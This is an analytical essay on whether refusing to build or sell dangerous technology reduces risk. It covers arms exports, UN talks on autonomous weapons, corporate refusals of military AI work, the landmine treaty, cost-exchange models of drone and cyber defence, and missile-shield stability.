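Refusing makes no difference only in the first case, and in the last it makes things worse. A loss of quality can lower q, as when a less accurate weapon wins fewer battles, or raise it, as when the weapon hits more civilians. The formula understates the value of a delay if others use the time to agree on limits or prepare a defence.

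A replacement also becomes more likely as the number of competitors grows. If each competitor independently has a 50% chance of accepting, the chance that at least one accepts is 50% with one competitor, 88% with three and 98% with six. In practice the decisions aren't independent, since one refusal can encourage others to refuse or make the contract more profitable for whoever accepts.

### The reply from the arms trade

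In 2014 the Hong Kong police used British-made tear gas against pro-democracy protesters. Philip Hammond, then the British foreign secretary, said that the police could have bought it from the United States. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the inconsequence argument and points out that it is hard to establish. An exporter would have to know how much other suppliers are offering, at what price and when, and whether their governments might refuse a licence. In 2015 Britain licensed a company to sell Hong Kong unlimited quantities of tear gas and other crowd-control equipment. With a licence like that, the government doesn't know how much it has allowed the company to sell, so it can't claim to know that the sales made no difference.

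Some objections to taking part apply even if others would fully replace an abstainer. In an example by the philosopher Victor Tadros, a soldier is about to kill a villager and offers a traveller some jellybeans to do it instead. The villager dies either way, but Tadros thinks it would surely be wrong for the traveller to accept. Christensen notes that most arms exporters differ from this traveller because they get paid whether or not anyone fires the weapons. He suggests that the exporters are at fault for treating the weakness of a regime's victims as a chance to profit.

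His main reply is about what he calls expressed harm. Protesters who find out where the gas came from may reasonably conclude that Britain doesn't care what happens to them, and this insult adds to the injury from the gas. The seller can reduce this harm by explaining its decision, and the harm doesn't occur if the victims never find out who sold the gas. The insult also may not be additional if another country would otherwise have sold the gas and insulted them in the same way.

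Only the objections about price, quantity and timing concern how dangerous the weapons will be. Expressed harm is bad for the victims, but it doesn't change the chance of an attack. The objection to profiting from people's weakness doesn't depend on consequences. An engineer could refuse for either of these last two reasons without being able to say that refusing made anyone safer. Christensen also assumes that the sales do no good, so his reply doesn't settle what to do if you expect to build a safer version than your replacement would.

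### Negotiations on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Sources disagree on whether armies already use them. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that humans still remotely control the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza, while campaigners quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) say that drones able to strike on their own have already been deployed in some conflicts. Many countries could build simple versions. Wilmes and van Waas (2024), in *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities*, cite an estimate that at least 102 countries had active military drone programmes in 2020, and armies can quickly adapt civilian products. The premise that others can do the work an abstainer declines is therefore about as safe for these weapons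 as for any technology.

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member countries and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In September 2026 a group of government experts finished three years of work on what rules might contain. The group affirmed in its report that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. But according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened the report. The final text leaves out references to ethics and to the weapons' design, development, predictability and reliability.

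The convention's five-yearly review conference followed in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The United States wanted five years of work on non-binding guidelines. After talks through the final night, the conference gave the expert group two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty was still possible. But the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026.

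Counts of how many countries support a treaty differ because they measure different commitments. In October 2026, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate one. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) cites a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, in which 130 countries support binding rules and about a dozen oppose them. Before the November conference, 76 states had said they were ready to move to negotiations. Seventy of them were members of the convention, which is a majority of its members but not enough under the consensus rule.

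The opponents include several of the countries most likely to build the weapons. The United States, Russia and Israel oppose binding rules, and Russia led the resistance in November, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of The Guardian's reporting. The same article says China supports a new protocol or is at least open to one. In 2024, China, India, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine abstained on a General Assembly resolution about these weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) notes that many of the states that opposed the resolution or abstained were investing heavily in military AI. Reports conflict on France and Germany. WGCU lists them among at least 50 countries that want a strict timetable for binding rules, while Antena 3 lists them among the countries developing AI weapons that preferred a non-binding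 agreement.

The United States has become more opposed to international rules on military AI. It voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject in 2024 but against a similar one in 2025, partly out of concern that the resolution might lead towards global governance of the technology (Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

### Staying out or shaping the technology

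Supporters of a ban doubt that careful builders could make autonomous weapons acceptable. The laws of war forbid attacking soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, worries that an autonomous weapon would miss signs of injury or surrender that a person would notice. Human rights groups add that the technology is getting cheaper, and that each army that adopts it makes it more likely to reach terrorists and repressive police forces. Even a country that builds these weapons carefully may therefore help others get versions with fewer safeguards.

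The American government argues that weapons with appropriate autonomy can endanger civilians less than weapons without it. Its paper for the November conference, quoted in *Машина не трябва да решава дали човек да умре*, also argues that governments can update non-binding rules faster as the technology changes, and that a treaty would create separate legal rules for the countries that ratified it. The first claim is plausible for some weapons, such as a missile that can detect when it is heading for the wrong target. But a government that wanted builders to make autonomous weapons safer would have little reason to remove predictability and reliability from the expert group's report.

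If a customer can easily replace a company, the company achieves little by refusing to supply the customer or by demanding safer terms, because the customer can turn to a less demanding supplier. A company that is hard to replace can achieve more either way. Being easy to replace is therefore a poor reason for a company to take part in the hope of improving the result.

### A simulated race in military autonomy

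A country can also abstain partially by building autonomous weapons but insisting on more human control than its rival does. Wilmes and van Waas simulated this case at the Dutch defence research organisation TNO. Nation A starts with the larger economy, better weapons and faster procurement. Nation B has a smaller but faster-growing economy. Each decides how many autonomous systems it wants based on its estimate of how many the other has, which may be about 25% too high or too low. Because A has stricter ethical standards, it needs more operators for each system and trains them for longer.

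They ran the model 5,000 times over 30 simulated years, varying the assumptions each time. They counted an arms race whenever a nation's defence spending rose by more than half within five years. The winner is the nation with the more effective fleet at the end, measured by the number of systems multiplied by their average effectiveness. They also tested two policies. In one, both nations allow autonomous systems to act only after a human approves. In the other, A holds B back by restricting its access to money, scientists and components. The last two columns of the table combine their results.

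| Policy | Runs with a race | Races A wins | Runs without a race that A wins | All runs A wins | All runs in which A loses a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 26% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Both limit autonomy | 29% | 12% | 49% | 38% | 26% |
| A obstructs B | 10% | 87% | 85% | 85% | 1% |

The paper's abstract says that most runs lead to arms races, but the results put the figure at about 40%.

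A tends to fall behind when it needs many more operators than B. It also struggles when B responds quickly to its build-up, and it wins only when it procures systems faster than B. As a made-up example of the staffing problem, if a drone costs 2 and each operator costs 1, a nation that needs three operators per drone gets 20 drones for a budget of 100, while one that needs a single operator gets 33. The first nation can keep up only if its drones are two-thirds more effective, and a limit on autonomy removes one way to achieve that.

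Wilmes and van Waas warn that the limit reduces the share of races that A wins from 26% to 12%. But it also makes races rarer, so A's overall chance of finishing ahead hardly changes, and A loses a race in fewer runs. A government worried about the race itself could reasonably prefer the limit. Obstructing B looks much better for A, but the model assumes that obstruction works and costs nothing, even though the methods the paper discusses include trade embargoes and assassinating scientists. If B obstructs A in return, the races disappear and A finishes ahead in 97% of runs.

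The model includes no fighting, so it counts the expense of human control but not its possible benefits, such as preventing a mistaken attack or stopping two automated forces from escalating. The simulation therefore gives a reason to worry about the cost of human control, but it can't show that a country would be safer without human control. A country would also avoid much of the penalty if each of its operators could safely supervise more systems.

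### Companies that refused military work

Google is the best-known example of a company giving up military AI work. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, used machine learning to pick out objects in drone video. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew its contract, which ended in 2019. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but he said in the same statement that Google would continue to work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

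The Pentagon continued Maven after Google's refusal. The data-analysis company Palantir became the project's main supplier, and in 2024 it won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which by then was helping American forces find targets. Google's refusal may have delayed the project, but the effect is hard to isolate because the project was also expanding and changing.

In February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles. In the post announcing the change, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. This goes further than the argument that someone else would do the work, because it assumes the replacement would be worse. That may be true when the replacement is a rival of the democracies, but the company that took over Maven when Google left was also American.

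Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested whether a company can shape military AI by supplying it. Anthropic provided its Claude models for national security work, including a special version for government, but refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wanted suppliers to accept "all lawful uses" (PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026)). Amodei said in a public statement in February 2026 that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence, but that current AI wasn't reliable enough for them. He also offered to help the Pentagon move smoothly to another supplier if it dropped Anthropic.

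The Pentagon dropped Anthropic and declared it a supply chain risk. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks the same night, but the replacement itself took longer, since the government gave itself six months to stop using Claude. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the agreement also prohibited mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If the Pentagon honours those terms, the agreement may still achieve some of Anthropic's aims. But a commander can be responsible for a weapon that chooses its own targets, so the second term could permit what Anthropic had refused.

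The courts have reached different conclusions under different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, found a parallel designation unlawful under a statute aimed at adversaries who might sabotage government systems. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's exclusion under a broader law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law didn't cover a contractor's open and honest enforcement of its restrictions (Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

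The ruling lets the Pentagon stop its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, although other parts of the government can still buy it. A company that refuses a contract can therefore lose more than that contract. This makes other companies less likely to refuse, so any company that does is easier to replace.

### Treaties without the major powers

Because the consensus rule may block a treaty on autonomous weapons again in 2028, some supporters want willing countries to negotiate one elsewhere. Their model is the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines. Countries frustrated by slow progress in UN talks negotiated it separately. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined, but most of the world did, and members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The convention also seems to have influenced the United States,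 which WGCU notes gradually stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpile, though President Biden approved sending some to Ukraine in 2024.

The convention could do this much without the major powers because when an army stops laying mines, no other country lays them in its place. A company that refuses to sell mines to an army that wants them, by contrast, can be replaced by another seller. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly reduce accidents and misuse by its own members and shrink the market for the weapons, even if Russia and the United States stayed out. It would do much less to protect members from a Russian attack.

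Five countries have since left the landmine convention because of that weakness. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which had used mines extensively in Ukraine, and their governments wanted mines to help defend their borders. Ukraine, also a member, announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the convention has no provision for that. Norway also borders Russia but chose to stay.

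The five countries had been willing to hold back without Russia while an invasion seemed unlikely. They left when the harm they might suffer from holding back seemed to have grown, which is the factor Jervis thought mattered most. The convention allows withdrawal with six months' notice, but a country at war when the notice runs out remains bound until the fighting ends, so a threatened country has to decide early.

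For landmines, six months is a manageable delay, because mines are simple to make. A country that gave up autonomous weapons could face a longer delay, since it would need software, training data and experience of using the weapons. It could shorten the delay by keeping drones that need a human's approval to attack and doing enough research to be able to remove that step. But autonomy is hard to measure, as Wilmes and van Waas point out, so rivals might not believe that the country was still abstaining. It would also need some protection, such as defences against drones, while it caught up.

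## What countermeasures can stop, and at what cost

Defences against drones or any other weapon help only if they are ready before a rival attacks. During China's Warring States period, followers of the philosopher Mo Zi tried to dissuade rulers from attacking their neighbours, and spread knowledge of defensive warfare so that attacks would fail. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, thinks this may be the earliest attempt to speed up some technologies to limit the harm done by other technologies.

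### Building the defence first

The modern version of this idea, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's differential technology development, means speeding up technologies that reduce risks and delaying those that increase them, so that the protection arrives first. The protection can be a defence such as a vaccine, a safety device that makes the dangerous technology less harmful, or a substitute for it. Sandbrink and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, cite low-emission technologies as a case where this has already happened.

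Sandberg favours this approach partly because he is pessimistic about bans. He finds that they tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities or when few people want it, and to fail when small groups can develop it cheaply and have strong reasons to. Even if somebody will eventually build most dangerous technologies, governments may be able to influence which ones come first. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks earlier vaccines would have prevented the epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas. But nobody planning those voyages could have known that vaccines would matter so much, and governments today may be just as bad at picking the right defence in advance.

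Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in ten years and a countermeasure in fifteen. If each year without protection carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is about 10%. Bringing the countermeasure forward by three years reduces the risk to about 4%, and so does delaying the technology by three years. If both happen, the countermeasure arrives first. Restraint therefore makes a late countermeasure more useful, provided researchers can design it before they have seen exactly what it has to stop.

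Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his version "defensive acceleration". In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues for faster progress on defences against physical attack, disease, hacking and misinformation. He prefers defences that don't give more power to a central authority, because they protect people even if the wrong side is in charge. He thinks a general slowdown would have serious drawbacks and be unstable, since whoever cheated most would get ahead.

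For Buterin, a leading advocate of defence, the most compelling objection is that there may not be enough time. Building all these defences could take decades, while his critics expect AGI within about three years and superintelligence three years later. His first answer is to make people who use, supply or develop AI legally liable for the harm it does. If that weren't enough, he would want a way to make everyone abstain at a critical moment, by cutting the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. For example, industrial AI hardware could stop working unless three international bodies approved it every week.

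The Course Correct, a blog, argues that whether a technology favours defence or attack depends partly on what the attacker wants. It criticises a "naive" version of defensive acceleration that treats a technology as good for one or the other. In one of its examples, an invader needs three times the defender's spending to take half of a country but only equal spending to take the whole country, because the defenders would be spread too thin. A drone defence might be good enough to keep an army supplied but not to protect a power station that a single hit could disable.

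### Price and leakage

A countermeasure must let few enough attacks through, and it must be cheap enough that the attacker can't exhaust the defender by adding more weapons. The usual measure of cost is the cost-exchange ratio, which is the defender's cost of stopping one attacking unit divided by the attacker's cost of adding one. At a ratio of 3, the defender must spend three dollars for each dollar the attacker spends.

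Suppose 100 attackers approach, the defender fires two interceptors at each, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. An attacker gets through only if both miss, which has a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2). The defender uses 200 interceptors and about four attackers get through. If A attackers face D interceptors, each with a chance P of hitting, the expected number of attackers that get through is A(1 − P)^(D/A).

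| Interceptors per attacker | Interceptors used | Attackers that get through | Chance that none gets through | Extra interceptors per extra attacker stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | almost 0 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 200 | 4 | 2% | 6.25 |
| 3 | 300 | 0.8 | 45% | 31 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.16 | 85% | 156 |

Missile defence is difficult mainly because four nuclear warheads that get through could destroy four cities, whereas a country at war can bear four small drones getting through. The last column shows how the two tests conflict. The first 100 interceptors stop 80 attackers, and the fourth 100 are expected to stop less than one. If an interceptor costs a tenth as much as an attacker, the first 100 cost about 0.13 times as much as the attackers they stop, and the fourth 100 cost almost 16 times as much.

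Defence can be much cheaper when the defender has time to see whether the first shot hit before firing the second. It then needs only about 120 interceptors, 100 for the first round and 20 for the attackers that round missed, and the same four attackers get through. Faster weapons don't leave enough time to do this.

The formula also assumes that each interceptor hits or misses independently of the others. If the attacking side finds a trick that works against all of them, such as a better decoy, the second interceptor is likely to fail for the same reason as the first. A trick that cut the chance of a hit from 80% to 40% would let 36 attackers through instead of four.

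An interception can be worthwhile even when the ratio is above 1. Firing a $1 million missile at a $35,000 drone makes sense if the drone would otherwise destroy a $10 million transformer and the defender has plenty of missiles. The ratio matters more in a long war, when the attacker can keep adding drones. A country much poorer than its attacker may not be able to keep up even with a ratio below 1.

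### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that the outcome of a conflict often changes when attacker and defender both double their spending. In the paper's model of hacking, a computer system has N flaws, and the attacker and the defender each search for them. The attacker can use any flaw that it has found and the defender hasn't. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker will have A × (N − D)/N usable flaws on average.

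When both sides increase their spending equally, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 that the defender has missed, because the two rarely find the same ones. The attacker has 25 when each side finds 50, but only 9 when each finds 90 and none when each finds all 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe get the same pattern for invasions. When both armies are small, the defender leaves gaps that the attacker can exploit by concentrating its forces, but a large enough army can defend the whole front.

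The pattern holds only if the defender can cover everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible against missiles, because a huge number of interceptors would get in each other's way. Under the formula above, doubling both sides to 200 attackers and 400 interceptors doubles the number of attackers that get through, from four to eight. They think saturation is more plausible against swarms of drones, since defending drones could hover, coordinate and deal with several attackers in turn. But current Ukrainian interceptors mostly destroy themselves by crashing into a target, so the missile formula probably describes them better.

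The hacking model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, that the defender fixes every flaw it finds, and that the two sides search independently. If programmers add flaws faster than the defender can find them, the favourable stage may never arrive. The assumption of independent searches may be too pessimistic for the defender. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, leaving fewer that only the attacker has found.

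In that model, an attacker's effort doesn't make the defender's tools any worse. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, adds this possibility. Attackers study the defences they face and invest in evading them, so their investment both strengthens the attack and weakens the defence. In a simplified version that starts from an even chance of a breach, the probability of a breach is

h / (h + 1 + ed)

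where h is the strength of the attack, d is the defender's investment and e is how effective that investment is. Suppose that by investing in AI the attacker raises h from 1 to 1.5 and lowers e from 1 to 0.5.

| Defender's investment (d) | Chance of a breach before the attacker invests | After it invests | Gain to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| 3 | 20% | 37.5% | 17.5 points |
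| 30 | 3.1% | 8.6% | 5.4 points |

A moderate defence nearly doubles what the attacker gains by investing, because it gives the attacker something to evade. A defender may therefore provoke investment that nobody would have made against an undefended system. The defender is still better off with the defence, because its risk is 37.5% instead of 60%. A very strong defence makes the attacker's investment less worthwhile again. Bono finds that the race settles at a single level as long as attackers can't wear down defences too quickly. If defences are very fragile, there may be several outcomes.

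Bono also considers a defender with many points of entry and a fixed capacity to watch them. Suppose that with one point of entry, an extra unit of attack changes the risk half as much as an extra unit of defence. With ten, it changes the risk five times as much if a warning at one point doesn't help at the others. If every warning helps at every point, the ratio is half again. Bono infers that companies spend too much on private defences, which mostly push attackers towards someone else, and too little on sharing warnings. This is plausible, but he argues it by analogy rather than deriving it from a model with several defenders.

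Attackers who want money may eventually give up. In Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, which adapts a Cold War model of weapons deployment, each attempt at a break-in costs the attacker c and has a probability s of success, and one success is worth G. The attacker makes as many attempts as are worth the cost. Attacking doesn't pay at all if s is below 1 − exp(−c/G), which is about 1% when a success is worth 100 times the cost of an attempt. Their formulas give these results for that case:

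| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts worth making | Chance of at least one break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 99% |
| 10% | 22 | 91% |
| 2.7% | 37 | 63% |
| 1.5% | 27 | 34% |
| 0.9% | 0 | 0% |

Cutting an attacker's chance of success per attempt from 50% to 10% hardly helps, because the attacker tries more often. Most of the benefit comes just before the attacker gives up, a point Ebel and Mitra call the "price of deterrence". A defender may therefore do best either to spend enough to reach that point or to spend very little.

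Deterrence becomes more expensive when attacks get cheaper. If AI cut the cost of an attempt to a tenth, a defender that had been safe with a 0.9% chance of a break-in per attempt would face about 240 attempts and an 89% chance of at least one break-in. The model assumes that attempts are independent and that the attacker is rational and cares only about expected profit. A government that badly wants a particular secret places a much higher value on success (G), so deterring it may be unaffordable. Bono expects such attackers to switch to simpler methods instead of giving up.

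### Drones over Ukraine

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with Shaheds, propeller-driven drones of Iranian design that cost as little as $35,000 each, according to Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026). A Patriot missile costs over $3 million, about 85 times as much as the drone, so that is the cost ratio even if the missile always hits. In 2025 Ukraine began mass-producing small interceptor drones that crash into their targets. Military Times reports that they cost $3,000 to $5,000 each and have an average success rate of over 60%. By early 2026 they accounted for a third of the Russian aerial targets destroyed over Ukraine.

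At a success rate of 60%, one interception takes about 1.7 interceptors and costs between $5,000 and $8,300. But Military Times also reports that interceptors flew about 6,300 sorties in February and destroyed just over 1,500 drones, or one for every 4.2 sorties. The two rates may measure different things. For example, the sorties may include interceptors that never reached a target and flew home. The table shows the cost-exchange ratio at each rate, assuming for the second that Ukraine lost every interceptor it launched.

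| Target and its price | Ratio at 60% success | Ratio at 4.2 interceptors per target |
|---|---|---|
| Molniya, $1,500 | 3.3–5.6 | 8.4–14 |
| Shahed, $35,000 | 0.14–0.24 | 0.36–0.60 |
| Lancet, $68,000 | 0.07–0.12 | 0.19–0.31 |

The Molniya and Lancet are attack drones that Russia uses near the front. Their prices come from Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026), and the Lancet's is a high estimate. The interceptors are cheaper than the Shaheds and Lancets they target, even on the less favourable figures. They aren't cheaper than Molniyas, so Ukraine needs less expensive defences against those, such as nets, guns or jamming.

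These ratios leave out much of the cost. Delo.ua's *Реактивные "Шахеды" изменяют цену защиты* (2026), a Ukrainian analysis, argues that the cost of an interception should also include a share of the radars, communications, training and round-the-clock crews. Russia's economy is also nearly ten times the size of Ukraine's, so at a ratio of 0.24, Ukraine would have to spend about 2.4 times as large a share of its economy on stopping Shaheds as Russia spends on them, unless its allies paid.

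The Ukrainian General Staff has published these interception rates for autumn 2026:

| Period | Target | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| October | Conventional Shaheds | 89% |
| October | Jet-powered Shaheds | 66% |
| 29 October to 4 November | Lancets and Molniyas | 91% |
| 22–28 November | Conventional Shaheds and decoys | 91% |
| 22–28 November | Jet-powered Shaheds | 77% |

All of these figures come from one side in the war. UA.NEWS's *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) excludes decoys from the October figures, while the late November figures include them. Libertad Digital notes that the front-line figure covers a single week, but it doesn't say how Ukraine stopped the drones. The figure implies that about 720 drones got through that week.

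Russia's main response has been to fit Shaheds with jet engines. The faster drones give defenders less time to spot them and to try again after a miss, and some are too fast for the cheap interceptors. According to UA.NEWS's *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*, jet-powered models made up nearly 60% of the drones launched in the last week of November and, by its figures, more than three-quarters of those that got through.

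Ukraine seems to be catching up with Russia's jet-powered drones. Antena 3's *Ucraina doboară până la 80% din dronele rusești cu reacție* reports that Ukraine intercepted about 60% of them in early September and 74–77% in October, higher than the General Staff's figure for that month. In UA.NEWS's *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026), President Volodymyr Zelenskyy puts the rate at about 70% in late November. But most interceptors fast enough to catch a jet cost $20,000 to $70,000. One Ukrainian company hopes to make them for $7,000, and Delo.ua mentions another model at under $10,000. Russia's switch to jet engines has therefore made Ukraine's defence several times more expensive, though the jets presumably cost Russia more too.

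Russia has also sent more drones and made them harder to hit. Military Times describes foam and plywood decoys, which make up about a third of mass attacks, and infrared lights that blind the interceptors' pilots. In May, Ukraine's defence minister said that interceptor drones' success rate against Shaheds had doubled in four months, but that the number Russia launched each month was growing by 35% (Interfax-Ukraine, 2026, *Shahed interception rate by interceptor drones doubles over past four months*). If launches grow by 35%, a defence that stops 80% of drones has to stop 85% to keep more from getting through.

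Kallenborn, in *Swords and Shields*, expects autonomous weapons to be cheaper for defenders, because a defensive weapon may not have to move and its designers know where it will be used. This partly fits Ukraine, where an interceptor doesn't have to fly hundreds of miles or carry a large warhead, but does have to catch its target. The Independent's *Ukraine is leveraging its powerful* quotes the analyst Federico Borsari, who considers cheap interceptors central to defence against drones but warns against seeing them as "a silver bullet", since they depend on sensors, fast command and skilled operators.

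Cheap interceptors also can't stop ballistic missiles. Ukraine needs Patriots for those, and Zelenskyy complains that deliveries are late and that the United States is giving priority to the Middle East. The main benefit of cheap interceptors may be that Ukraine no longer has to use its few Patriots on drones.

### Finding flaws before attackers do

Defence is more promising in software, because a patch costs almost nothing to copy and a system has a finite number of flaws. Software defenders also have advantages that an air force lacks, such as full access to the system they are protecting.

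Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested whether AI is better at attacking or defending by staging 23 matches between two AI teams. Each team had 15 minutes to protect one computer and break into its opponent's identical one. Defenders patched at least one flaw in 54% of cases, while attackers gained access in 28%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But some patches knocked out the service the computer was meant to provide. Defenders patched a flaw and kept everything running in only 24% of cases, and in 15% they also prevented every break-in. Neither figure differs significantly from the attackers' 28%.

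With so few matches, a real advantage for either side could easily have gone unnoticed. The defenders also started with full control of their computers, while the attackers had only an address. All the teams used a model from May 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. But it is still difficult to repair a system while people are using it. Bono makes the same point about companies that use AI to attack themselves. They can find their own flaws, but fixing each one safely takes time that an attacker doesn't need.

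When a new AI model is good at finding flaws, its developer can help by giving it to defenders before selling it to everyone. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model with 100 flaws, if both sides get the tool at the same time and each finds 50, the attacker has 25 usable flaws. If a head start lets the defender find and fix 80, the attacker has 10. Delaying releases to protect the American lead over China therefore does much more for security if defenders use the model in the meantime than if nobody does.

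Mathematical proof may do better than searching for flaws one by one. A programmer can prove that a program has no flaws of a certain kind, and a computer can check the proof. This used to take too long for most software. Proving the core of the seL4 operating system correct took about 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that Claude, working with the company Theorem, had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it had found.

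Proving that software is free of certain flaws comes close to what Garfinkel and Dafoe call saturation, where the defender has covered everything and extra effort no longer helps the attacker. However, each proof covers only the properties someone chose to prove. The proof for one library rules out crashes from memory errors in single-threaded test programs, for inputs up to a set size. An attacker can still look for other kinds of flaw, or trick an employee into giving away a password.

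### Organisations that do not patch

A patch protects only those who install it. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) distinguish companies such as Google, which used AI to find a flaw in a widely used database program before its release, from what they call trailing-edge organisations. These run old software, have few security staff and are slow to install updates. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of UK businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication.

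Neglecting security may have been a reasonable gamble. Break-ins took skilled people a long time, and vulnerable companies far outnumbered skilled attackers, so most companies could expect to be left alone. In Ebel and Mitra's terms, attacking a small target was not worth the cost. Murphy and Stone expect AI to change this by replacing much of the human work. They think many organisations will invest in security only after attacks have done them serious damage.

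AI will probably also shorten the time available for patching. Murphy and Stone cite earlier research in which turning a flaw into a working attack took about three weeks on average, so a company that installed updates within two weeks could expect to be in time. If AI cuts those three weeks to two days, even the 32% with a two-week policy may be too late. Publishing a patch can also increase the risk for those who haven't installed it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw.

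A head start is worth much less when many organisations don't install patches. Suppose a third of organisations install them in time and the rest never do. In the example above, early access cuts the number of usable flaws from 25 to 10 for the organisations that patch, but leaves all 50 of the attacker's discoveries usable against the others. The average across all organisations falls only from about 42 to 37. Getting another third to patch would reduce it to about 23. After a certain point, automatic updates therefore help more than better tools for finding flaws. Buterin suggests making the owners of hacked equipment liable when an AI uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it.

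### Restraint by one developer

A developer can also try to keep hacking skills out of its models. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid about a sixth of the improvement.

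The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but if attempts were independent, an attacker who tried each task twice would fail only about 4% of the time. Much of a model's hacking ability is probably general programming skill, which a company can't remove without ruining its product. Moonshot also published the model's weights in November, so anyone with enough computing power can try to train the missing knowledge back in. Attackers can also use another model instead.

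Still, Moonshot's restraint has one advantage over a patch. A patch works against attackers using any model, but only on computers whose owners install it. Removing dangerous knowledge from a model gives some protection even to organisations that don't install patches, as long as attackers have no better model.

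## When defensive work alarms or equips the rival

Ukraine's interceptor drones can't hurt Russia unless Russia attacks, and a software patch threatens nobody, but other defences can make a race more dangerous. A shield against nuclear missiles may take away a rival's ability to retaliate, and the rival may build more weapons to restore that ability. Research on defence against biological weapons may involve making one, or making something so similar that outsiders can't tell the difference.

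### Why a shield can look like part of an attack

The US Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome* (2025) defines strategic stability as a situation in which no nuclear-armed rival has an incentive to strike first or build up its arsenal. A missile shield can create both incentives even if it is far too weak to stop a full attack.

Suppose a country has 300 warheads and its rival has a shield that can stop 50. If the country attacks first, 250 warheads get through. But if the rival attacks first and destroys 85% of the country's warheads, only 45 remain, and the shield can stop them all. The shield therefore gives the rival little protection unless it strikes first.

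The table shows how many warheads the country would need to be sure that 50 could still get through after a first strike.

| Warheads the shield can stop | Warheads that must survive | Arsenal needed if 15% survive | Arsenal needed if a third survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 333 | 150 |
| 50 | 100 | 667 | 300 |
| 200 | 250 | 1,667 | 750 |

If 15% of the country's warheads would survive a first strike, it needs almost seven more for each extra one the shield can stop. It needs fewer if it hides its missiles better, for example on submarines or mobile launchers. It also has to plan for the shield it may face in 15 years. If it thinks the shield might one day stop 200 warheads, it may build 1,667, even if the shield never stops more than 50. Lamb and Grego (2026) argue in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* that a shield can therefore be both ineffective and dangerous.

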